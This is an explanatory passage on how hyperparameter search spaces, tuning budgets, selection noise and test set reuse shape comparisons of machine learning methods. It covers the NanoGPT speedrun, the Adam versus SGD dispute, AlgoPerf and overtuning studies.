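*OmniOpt* (2026) notes that some optimizers are useful mainly because they work with a wider range of learning rates, and that they may perform worse than a carefully tuned alternative. Hyperball seems to have a similar benefit. In tests with networks of different depths and widths, its best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary versions of AdamW and Muon. A researcher could therefore tune a small model and reuse the learning rate on a larger one with less risk.

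Authors should say whether they are claiming that their method is better when both methods are fully tuned or better after a limited number of trials, such as ten. To support the second claim, they need to report scores at a stated tuning budget.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Another way to get a strong baseline is to reward other people for improving it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), an entry must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed validation set using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Entrants may change almost anything except the data, but they must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target.

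Someone who makes the existing program faster just by tuning it can claim the record, so a badly tuned baseline is an opportunity for anyone who notices it. Several records show how much the source of a gain matters:

| Date | Main change | Previous record, in minutes | New record, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate and a newer way to encode word order | 45 | 31.4 |
| 4 October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 | 24.9 |
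| 18 October 2024 | Newer version of the PyTorch library | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| January 2025 | One setting reduced from 30 to 15 | 3.57 | 3.4 |

The program with Muon was 1.8 times as fast as the original 45-minute baseline, but about 1.3 times as fast as the record it beat. If a paper had introduced Muon together with the June changes and compared the result with the baseline, readers might have credited Muon with the whole 1.8-fold speedup. The smaller figure is close to what Wen and colleagues later measured on small models. Upgrading PyTorch cut the time by 8% without any change to the method, so two research groups using different versions could easily report a false gain.

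By January 2025 the NanoGPT speedrun record was just under three minutes. Later that year it fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which notes that many of the latest improvements had been published only in the project's repository.

The contest has weaknesses as a test of methods. Entrants keep adjusting the program around its current components, so a new optimizer may look bad until someone retunes the rest. They also develop and judge their entries on the same validation set. The improvements may not work on larger models, an objection the organisers concede they can't fully answer. As partial evidence that they do, the organisers scaled up the October 2024 program to 1.5 billion weights and matched an older model's performance on a language test for $233 instead of $576.

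A separate track is better for comparing optimizers because it fixes the model and data and counts training steps. Wen and colleagues reported in 2026 that AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279, while Muon took 3,325. Muon was therefore 1.7 times as fast, a larger speedup than any in the main results of the 2025 benchmark. But the AdamW figure comes from a single run, and only the Muon entry is labeled "tuned". Anyone who thinks AdamW could do better can tune it and submit a new run.

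## How the search space and budget can decide which method wins

Two research groups can tune the same two methods carefully, report everything honestly and still disagree about which is better, because they searched different ranges of values or ran different numbers of trials. This is why Bergstra and colleagues say the question of how good a model is is ill-posed unless it specifies a search procedure and a time limit. They cite earlier work in which the accuracy of one family of vision models ranged from chance level to the best known at the time, depending only on the hyperparameters.

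"Making a Science of Model Search" proposes replacing hand-tuning with automated search, which it describes as "reproducible and unbiased". Automated search is more clearly reproducible than unbiased, because a researcher still chooses the ranges to search. If one method's range contains its best learning rates and the other's misses them, every run will repeat the same unfair comparison.

### The best score to expect from a given number of trials

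Suppose method A scores 80 with every configuration, while method B scores 90 with one configuration in ten and 70 with the rest. B's best score is higher, but a researcher who can run only a few trials will probably do better with A.

Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this trade-off. Let V be the score of one random trial. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n trials score at most v. Since random trials are independent, the probability of this is

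P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

The best score is exactly v if every trial scores at most v and at least one reaches it. To get that probability, subtract the chance that all n trials fall below v. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best score:

E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all possible scores v. Method B has only two. Its best score is 70 with probability 0.9ⁿ and 90 otherwise, so its expected best is

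70 × 0.9ⁿ + 90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 90 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ

| Trials | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 80 | 75.4 |
| 6 | 80 | 79.4 |
| 7 | 80 | 80.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 87.6 |
| 50 | 80 | 89.9 |

Method A leads with up to six trials, and method B leads with seven or more. Two papers, one with five trials per method and one with twenty, would therefore report opposite results, each correct for its own budget.

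The average doesn't show the risk in B. After seven trials, B has a 52% chance of having reached 90 and a 48% chance of still being at 70. It needs 29 trials to have a 95% chance of beating A.

A researcher who has finished 50 random trials can estimate the whole curve up to 50 without more training, by using the share of trials at or below each score in place of the true probability. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. For example, to estimate the best of ten from only ten trials, the formula in effect draws ten scores from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. Such draws miss the top score 35% of the time, although the real search found it. Drawing without putting scores back removes the bias. The bias matters little anyway when the researcher has run many more trials than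 the budget being estimated.

The calculation also requires independent trials, so it works for random search but not for hand-tuning or Bayesian optimization, where each trial depends on earlier ones.

Dodge and colleagues found cases in which the better model depends on the budget. In one, they ran 50 random trials each of two models that sort sentences into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple and old method, had the higher expected best score for budgets of fewer than about ten trials, and a convolutional neural network had the higher score for larger budgets. A neural network trial took 39 seconds on a GPU, while a logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. Logistic regression could therefore run 250 trials in the time the network needs for ten, so the network takes longer to overtake it when both are given equal time instead of equal trials.

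Another case compared word representations, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. With less than two hours of computing, a simple set called GloVe did best. With a medium budget of about six hours to a day, it was better to add a more elaborate set called ELMo and leave it unchanged, as an earlier paper had recommended. With ten days, it was better to train ELMo further on the task.

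They also used the curve to estimate budgets that papers had not reported. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, random search needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on one GPU, before its expected best score matched the published one. The original researchers presumably either tuned a great deal or started with good guesses.

A comparison with unequal budgets can still be informative if the method with fewer trials wins, since more trials would only increase its lead. But if the other method wins, either the method or its extra trials could be responsible. A new language model that beat the LSTM Melis and colleagues tuned for 1,500 trials would therefore be convincing after fifty trials of its own, but if it lost, the smaller budget could be the reason.

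Equal budgets don't guarantee fairness either, because the curve depends on the search space. If someone narrows B's search space until half of its configurations score 90, its expected best score after n trials becomes 90 − 20 × 0.5ⁿ. B then ties with A after one trial and leads from the second trial on. If someone picks a range that leaves out the good configurations, B scores 70 however long the search runs. Dodge and colleagues doubt there is any simple way to make such a comparison fair, partly because it is often impossible to measure how much earlier work went into choosing the ranges.

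### Adam against SGD

The best-known dispute of this kind is about optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each training step from a small random batch of examples. A common variant adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, also adjusts the step for each weight separately:

w ← w − α m / (√s + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and s is a running average of their squares. The last term, ε, is a constant that prevents division by zero. It is usually 10⁻⁸, and most researchers never change it.

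In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) urged researchers to reconsider Adam and its relatives. They compared two versions of SGD with three adaptive methods on four tasks. For each method, they tried about five initial learning rates, adding more if the best was at the edge of the range, and tuned how the rate decayed during training. They left the other hyperparameters at their defaults because a grid over all of them was infeasible, and the initial rate and its decay had mattered most. On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, and the best adaptive method, RMSProp, had 9.60%. The gaps on the other tasks were often smaller. For example, on one sentence-parsing task, SGD scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11 on validation data.

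This study was careful by most standards. The researchers ran every experiment five times, tuned all the methods to the same extent and published the learning rates they tried.

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, objected to the decision to leave ε alone. Suppose recent gradients have a typical size of 0.01 for one weight and 0.0001 for another. With ε at 10⁻⁸, Adam divides the first weight's step by about 0.01 and the second's by about 0.0001, which magnifies the second 100 times more than the first. With ε at 1, it divides them by 1.01 and 1.0001, so it treats them almost identically. Adam then behaves like SGD with momentum, provided the researcher raises the learning rate to compensate. Setting momentum to zero gives plain SGD. The three optimizers are therefore nested:

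SGD ⊆ SGD with momentum ⊆ Adam

If Adam can reproduce every configuration of SGD, its best configuration can't be worse than SGD's. If tuned Adam performs clearly worse than SGD in an experiment, the search must have left out some of Adam's useful settings.

Choi and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 comparison with the original code. When they tuned only the learning rate, SGD won as before. When they also tuned momentum and ε by random search, all the optimizers they tested reached nearly the same test error.

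Choi and colleagues did the same with results from *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of test problems for optimizers by Schneider, Balles and Hennig. The published baselines tuned only the learning rate, and SGD was slightly ahead on a language model trained on *War and Peace*. When Choi and colleagues tuned all the hyperparameters, Adam came first, momentum second and SGD last. The *DeepOBS* team had insisted on equal computing budgets for all methods, but this didn't correct for a search space that was too small for Adam.

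The best values of ε for the adaptive methods spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. The best result on ImageNet came from a variant of Adam with ε = 9,475, almost a trillion times the usual default. Choi and colleagues suggest treating Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimizers. On that view, Wilson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result holds only for Adam with a fixed ε.

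Adam's ability to imitate SGD is of little use if the search never finds the right settings. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) therefore included search effort when comparing optimizers. They define an optimizer as an update rule plus a probability distribution for its hyperparameters, which must be the same for every task. To choose the distributions, they ran a wide random search on each test problem, kept the configurations within 20% of the best result and fitted a curve to them. They then measured expected performance at different search budgets on nine tasks.

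At every budget, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the option most likely to win. The versions of SGD were about 20% behind it at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones. Tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters did worse at small budgets but came within 2–3% of it as the budget grew.

Tuning more settings can hurt a random search because each sensitive setting makes a random trial less likely to find a good configuration. Suppose one learning rate in five works well when Adam's other three settings stay at their defaults. If those three vary too, and each works over only a third of its range, only 1 configuration in 135 is good. Ten random trials would then find a good one 7% of the time instead of 89%.

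Teja S and colleagues accuse both earlier groups of choosing search ranges by hand for each dataset, which assumes knowledge that someone facing a new problem wouldn't have. This is a fair criticism of Choi's team, who settled on each search space after a preliminary round of trials, and sometimes a second. They later noticed that fewer than 20 trials would have been enough for many of their searches, but those searches covered ranges they had already narrowed. They admit that the effort of choosing the ranges is hard to quantify.

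But the distributions used by Teja S and colleagues weren't neutral. They fitted the distributions on the same test problems they then used to compare the optimizers, and they didn't count that work in the budget. They also capped ε at 1, far below the value that worked best on ImageNet, and sampled it independently of the learning rate, although a large ε needs a large learning rate. Their search would therefore seldom have reached the settings at which Adam behaves like SGD.

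The three studies are easier to reconcile once each result comes with its search:

| Study | What the researchers tuned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Learning rate and its decay, by grid | SGD beats Adam, clearly on CIFAR-10 |
| Choi and colleagues | All the optimizer's settings, in ranges chosen for each task | Adam is never worse than SGD |
| Teja S and colleagues | One distribution per optimizer for all tasks, at many budgets | Adam with only its learning rate tuned is the safest choice |

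The bottom row is most relevant to someone with ten trials and an unfamiliar problem. Someone who can run a hundred trials and knows roughly where to search is closer to the situation Choi and colleagues studied. None of the three shows that one optimizer is simply better.

### Cooper's demon

Cooper and colleagues use this dispute as their main example of "hyperparameter deception," in which one search space supports a conclusion and another supports its opposite. They reran the CIFAR-10 comparison with two grids. Using the grid with Adam's usual settings, they concluded that SGD outperforms Adam. When the grid also varied ε, the optimizers tied, so they concluded that SGD does not outperform Adam.

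A significance test wouldn't have revealed the problem. It can show that a difference is too large to come from random seeds, but the researcher chose the grid, and rerunning it doesn't show how the methods would have compared on another one.

"Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It" formalizes the problem with an imaginary demon, borrowed from Descartes, who wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can run searches with any permitted settings and seeds, delete results and hand over the rest. It represents the worst case, which could also happen by accident, since an honest researcher who picks a grid out of habit might pick the one the demon would have chosen.

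Their notation has two parts. Bp means that a researcher who reads the results concludes p, for example that SGD beats Adam. ◇ₜp means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring about p within an expected computing time of t. A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception within time t if

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

The demon must not be able to make the researcher conclude p in one way and not-p in another. The CIFAR-10 comparison fails this test because two different grids lead to opposite conclusions. Cooper and colleagues use modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, because nobody can sensibly assign a probability to the grid a researcher will choose.

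One defence is to be more sceptical. A sceptic, written B\*, accepts p only if an ordinary researcher would accept it and the demon could not have made that researcher accept the opposite:

B\*p ≡ Bp ∧ ¬◇ₜB¬p

The demon can't deceive this sceptic. If it could make the sceptic accept p, then by definition it would be impossible to make an ordinary researcher accept not-p in time t. But if it could also make the sceptic accept not-p, an ordinary researcher would have accepted not-p too, which is a contradiction.

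This proof is neat but hard to use, because the sceptic would have to know the outcome of every search the demon might run. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a practical version based on random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it. With 200 trials in 20 groups of ten, for example, all 20 groups would have to support the conclusion.

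They prove that this works if the demon can choose only among distributions where no configuration is more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. A group of K trials is then at most e^(γK) times as likely under one distribution as under another. The number of groups needed grows with the square root of the demon's computing time, so resisting a demon with 100 times as much time takes only ten times as many groups. But the number also grows exponentially with γK. If the distributions may differ by a factor of two and each group has ten trials, e^(γK) is 1,024.

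The assumption fails in the case that started the argument. A search that fixes ε at 10⁻⁸ gives every other value a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by a finite factor cannot give the probability those values have when ε varies. The theorem therefore covers moderate changes in how often a search draws each value, but not disagreements about which values to include.

Cooper and colleagues had to settle that question by experiment when they tried the defence. They kept raising the range of ε until Adam got worse, settled on a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹², and then ran 200 trials each for SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam. They also used a majority vote instead of requiring unanimity. They drew 11 sets of results at random, recorded the majority conclusion and repeated this 10,000 times.

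Of the votes, 79% went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, and 83% went against the claim that momentum beats Adam. With a threshold of 75%, the researchers would reject both claims. At 80%, they would reject only the one about momentum, and at 90% they would conclude nothing about either. The threshold is therefore another setting that someone has to choose. The proof assumes unanimity, so it doesn't cover the voting version.

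The guarantee only rules out contradictory conclusions, so a researcher who never drew a conclusion would also satisfy it. As Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish which method is better. Their practical advice, that researchers explain how they chose each range and extend it until performance starts to fall, may be more useful than the theorem.

### AlgoPerf's fixed rules

Researchers can also agree on the tuning rules before anyone sees the results. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) proposed AlgoPerf, a public contest with rules of this kind, organised through the benchmarking group MLCommons. They point out that the inventors of a new optimizer usually also control the baselines, which is a conflict of interest.

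One team that benchmarked optimizers argues that researchers can compare only specific versions of optimizers, each with its own search space, and not whole families. In the team's own baselines, two variants of Adam scored higher than two momentum methods, in large part because the team found it hard to build good search spaces for the momentum methods.

In AlgoPerf, whoever submits an optimizer also has to say how to tune it. Each entry trains networks for tasks such as translation, speech recognition and reconstructing MRI scans. The aim is to reach a set validation score as quickly as possible on identical hardware. There are two sets of rules:

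- Under external tuning, the entrant supplies one search space for all tasks. The organisers draw five configurations from it for each task and count the one that reaches the target fastest. They do this five times with different seeds and take the median.
- Under self-tuning, nobody tunes the entry from outside. It can use the same settings everywhere or adjust them as it trains, but any time it spends trying out settings counts towards its result.

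An entrant who loses can't blame the organisers for choosing a bad search range. An optimizer with many sensitive hyperparameters is also at a disadvantage, as it would be for a user who could run only five trials.

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, analysed the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, training networks about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW, a variant of Adam. Unlike Adam, Shampoo accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning and was the only entry to beat that contest's baseline, training about 8% faster.

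Comparing the winners of the two contests gives a rough idea of how much tuning helped. On the seven tasks that both completed, Distributed Shampoo, with five tuning trials per task, was about 24% faster than Schedule-Free AdamW, which had none. But a better optimizer could make up for a lack of tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW was about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline, which also had five trials per task, on the tasks they both completed.

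The scoring rule also mattered. One entry, CASPR Adaptive, received a valid time on only four of the eight tasks but still ranked third by average speed, because that average counts a missed target as reached just after the time limit. AlgoPerf's official score gives no credit for a missed target. The winners were more robust, staying the same in all but one case when Kasimbeg and colleagues removed one task at a time.

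Five trials is still an arbitrary budget, and later results suggest that a different number could change the ranking. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, so a run that needed half the limit scored 2. For runs that did not reach the target, they extrapolated from the progress made.

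| Optimizer | Hyperparameters tuned | Configurations with an average score of 0.2 or less | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

With up to five trials, DiLoCo had the highest expected score because almost none of its configurations failed. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon overtook it, just as method B overtakes method A. NAdamW was the best choice for using one configuration on every task, but Muon was well ahead when each task could be tuned separately. This helps explain why Muon can do well in studies like the one by Wen and colleagues, which tuned it for one kind of model, and less well in a contest that requires the same settings everywhere.

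For these curves, the researchers chose search ranges that they knew contained good settings for all nine tasks, which someone with a new problem couldn't do.

The 2026 report also covers a new self-tuning contest with 13 entries. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six of the nine tasks. Second place went to what was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. The entry was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, but the entrant had set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps. The tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the added average barely contributed. An entry that used AdEMAMix as intended came twelfth.

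Two entries used Muon and scored 0.28 and 0.42. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time and found that different hyperparameters accounted for about four-fifths of the gap and faster code for the rest. The better entry came sixth, but it would have come first if every target had been 12% easier.

AlgoPerf's fixed rules make its results clear but narrow in scope. The contest is also easier than real work in one way, because entrants can tell from the targets and time limits what score is achievable and roughly how long to train. AlgoPerf counts only the tuning done during scoring. Dahl and colleagues ran tens of thousands of trials while preparing their baselines, and a team that could run only a few hundred might have submitted a worse search space for the same optimizer.

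## How repeated trials select for luck

Even when two methods get equal tuning budgets and suitable search spaces, the best validation score from a search is usually higher than the configuration's true performance. Each score reflects both true performance and measurement noise, so picking the highest score favours configurations that the noise happened to help.

Suppose 50 configurations of an image classifier are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring configuration will score about 91.1%, or 1.1 points too high. On new data, with a new seed, it will score about 90%. By then the researcher may have come up with an explanation for the high score based on the configuration's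 dropout rate, which would be hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing). The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of trials, from 0.8 points for 10 trials to 1.6 points for 1,000.

Most searches also contain real differences, so the winner is partly better than the others and partly luckier. If the true accuracies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation e, the share of the winner's lead that is real is on average

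s² / (s² + e²)

With 50 configurations and noise of 0.5 points, the winner's lead over the average configuration divides up like this:

| Spread of true accuracies (s) | Apparent lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Once a search has narrowed to good configurations that differ by a few tenths of a point, most of the apparent improvement after that is luck, whether a person or an algorithm picks the trials.

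### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from the limited size of the validation set. If a network classifies a share p of all possible images correctly, its measured accuracy on n random images has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true accuracy of 90% and 3,600 validation images, this is 0.5 points. Halving it takes four times as many images.

Part of this noise cancels out when two configurations share a validation set, because unusually hard images lower both scores. For two equally accurate networks, the standard deviation of the difference in scores is √(d/n), where n is the number of images and d is the share that exactly one network gets right. With 3,600 images and 90% accuracy, the standard deviation is 0.7 points if the networks make unrelated mistakes (d = 18%), but only 0.3 points if d is 4%.

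The seed and the choice of which examples go into which set add more noise. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of noise by changing it 200 times while holding the others fixed. They did this on five tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting how molecules bind. Redrawing the data caused the most variance (the square of the standard deviation). Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples.

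The hyperparameter search itself also adds variance to results. Bouthillier and colleagues ran random search, Bayesian optimization, and grid search with slightly shifted ranges 20 times each, using up to 200 trials per search. With everything else fixed, repeating the search caused about as much variance on average as changing the starting weights. The total variation on a task was about as large as the typical published improvement.

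Bengio's advice to rerun the best few configurations with five to ten seeds therefore deals with only part of the problem. A common practice is to tune a method once, train the winner k times with different seeds and report the average. These runs share the same configuration and usually the same data split, so their scores are correlated. If each score has variance σ² and the average correlation between runs is ρ, the variance of the average is

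σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k

More runs shrink the left-hand term towards zero, but the right-hand term approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred runs are about as informative as two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues measured roughly this on RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it was their best result from changing only the starting weights.

Repeating the whole search for every run would remove the correlation between runs, but 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours. A compromise is to tune once and then change everything else between runs, including the data split. This took 21 hours and was equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task.

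Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion when comparing two methods. Comparing one run of each and requiring a gap the size of a typical published improvement wrongly declared a winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. They recommend comparing the methods on many random data splits and accepting the new one if its share of wins is reliably above half and could plausibly be 75% or more. With 50 splits, this rule wrongly declared a winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements.

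### When more tuning makes the result worse

An inflated validation score does no harm to the choice of configuration if the search still picks the right one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore define overtuning by what the search gave up. Let c_t be the configuration with the lowest validation error after t trials, and E(c_t) its error on new data. Then

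overtuning = E(c_t) − min[E(c₁), E(c₂), …, E(c_t)]

Suppose the lead changes hands twice during a search for the digit classifier:

| Trial at which the configuration took the lead | Validation error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 31 | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The overtuning is 2.7 − 2.5 = 0.2 percentage points, because the researcher would have done better to stop after trial 9. The gap between the final configuration's two errors, which Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting, is 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5 points.

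A gap between validation and test error can exist without any overtuning. In their example, one configuration has a validation error of 30% and a test error of 40%, and the next has 20% and 35%. The gap grows from 10 to 15 points, but switching was still correct because the newer configuration also has the lower test error. If every configuration had the same gap, the validation scores would still rank them correctly.

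To compare overtuning across tasks, they divide it by the largest improvement on new data that any leading configuration made over the initial one. In the table, this is 0.2/(3.2 − 2.5), or 0.29, so the search lost 29% of its progress. A value above 1, which they call severe overtuning, means the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in seven published collections of tuning results, mostly for tabular data. They found no overtuning in about 60% of searches and severe overtuning in about 10%. In 70% of searches, the loss from overtuning was less than a tenth of the progress made by tuning.

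These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no leading configuration improved on the first by at least 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point, if the metric is accuracy), because dividing by such a small number gives unstable results. Some of those searches may also have ended with a configuration worse than their first. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

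For a closer look at the causes, they analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, on datasets of 500 to 5,000 examples:

- **Amount of data.** The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500.
- **Type of model.** The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model.
- **Length of the search.** More trials made overtuning more likely, but the effect levelled off.
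- **Metric.** When overtuning occurred, it was larger with accuracy than with log loss, which also takes account of how confident each prediction was.

In a separate comparison, two Bayesian optimization methods, which use earlier validation scores to choose new trials, overtuned slightly more often than random search. When they overtuned, they lost about a quarter less of their progress than random search did. One of them also found configurations that did better on new data. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate model may smooth out some of the noise.

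The most dependable remedy was cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into five parts, trains the model five times, holding back a different part each time, and averages the five validation scores. Repeating this with five different divisions cut the odds of overtuning by almost 40% compared with a single validation set, but each trial then takes 25 training runs. That is reasonable for a small model on a table of 500 rows but rarely for a large neural network.

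Remedies that needed less compute had mixed results. Drawing a new data split for every trial helped in some settings that used a single validation set, but slightly increased overtuning overall. Stopping Bayesian optimization early helped only a little. An earlier study found that setting aside extra data to choose the final configuration could make results worse, because this left less data for the search.

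Tuning can be worthwhile even when it leads to overtuning. Schneider and colleagues compare a researcher who tries one configuration and gets a test error of 35% with another who tries ten and selects one with a test error of 22%, passing over one with 20%. Only the second researcher has overtuned, but that researcher's model is much better.

### Choosing configurations by their test scores

Keeping the test set out of the search is the usual protection against inflated scores, but many researchers don't do this. Sometimes a benchmark's organisers withhold the official test labels, so researchers tune on the public validation set and report their results on it too. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) finds this practice in well-known work, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

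They measured its effect by training 36,000 models, using eight networks on each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small one-dimensional relative of MNIST) and three language tasks: RTE, MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). For each network, they drew a new data split, trained 30 random configurations and noted which had the best validation score and which had the best test score. They repeated this 30 times.

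The inflation is the difference in test accuracy between the configuration chosen by test score and the one chosen by validation score. It can't be negative, since both come from the same 30. The ranges below cover the eight networks on each benchmark, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Average inflation | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
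| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |
| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of network and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. On CIFAR-10, selecting by validation score gave the same result as selecting by test score in almost half of the runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration.

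Comparing the inflation with the standard deviation between runs understates the problem, because averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation but not inflation. For BERT on RTE, the inflation was 1.75 points and the standard deviation was 2.43. Averaging over 30 runs reduces the random error to 2.43/√30, or about 0.44 points, but leaves the inflation at 1.75.

Tuning on the test set matters most when only one of the methods being compared is tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues tested this by tuning one network on the test set and its rivals on the validation set. With this advantage, 18 of the 40 networks overtook at least one rival. BERT's accuracy on RTE, for example, rose from 67.9% to 69.6%, which put it ahead of two networks that had scored 68.4% and 68.5%.

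When they tuned every network on the test set, those two rivals rose to 70.0% and 70.5% and stayed ahead of BERT. Across all five benchmarks, only 2 of the 40 networks overtook a rival, and in both cases the rival had led by at most 0.3 points when tuned on the validation set. The top network was the same on every benchmark.

A further test on 2,000 separate but similar images checked whether the selected CIFAR-10 networks' inflated scores reflected real improvement. The networks chosen by test score averaged 86.12% and those chosen by validation score averaged 86.16%, so the advantage of choosing by test score had disappeared.

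Fregonara and colleagues don't recommend tuning on the test set, but they argue that researchers who do it should disclose it, and that their results can still be compared with others obtained the same way. The evidence for comparability covers only random search with 30 trials for every network. If one method got more trials than another, its results would probably be more inflated, and the rankings could change.

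Random search also can't exploit what earlier scores reveal about the test set. A person tuning by hand might notice that a change helps on a few test images and make more changes like it. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that hand-tuning, Bayesian optimization and Hyperband could all produce larger inflation, but they didn't test any of them.

### How badly a reused test set could mislead

Thousands of researchers have used the same few test sets for years, and mathematical theory suggests that this could be disastrous. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, state two bounds for k models and n test examples. If the researchers fix all the models before seeing any test scores, the largest error in those scores is on the order of

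√(log k / n)

If they choose each model after seeing the scores of earlier ones, the error can be as large as

√(k/n)

For 1,000 models and 10,000 test images, and leaving out constant factors, these formulas give about 2.6 and 32 percentage points.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to produce the larger kind of error. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The kept lists average only about 50.6% correct, but the combined list matches about 61% of the hidden labels. On new labels, it would be right half the time, because the scores gave the entrant information about the hidden labels but not about the task.

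Researchers don't usually attack their own test sets like this, so in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in published models. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet one.

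Recht and colleagues found that newer models lost less accuracy on new images than older ones did. Researchers had been tuning on the old test sets for years, so the newer models should have adapted to them more and lost more accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, so the better model's lead more than doubled. On average, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The models also stayed in almost the same order.

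Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they paid workers to judge whether each candidate image showed the right object. Average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set when they used the images that most workers had accepted, and 12 points lower when they chose images from the same pool in a different way.

The experiment can't rule out all overfitting. As the paper points out, tuning on the test set might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount without changing their ranking. A harder test can also widen the score gaps between accurate models, which could hide a small amount of overfitting in the newer ones.

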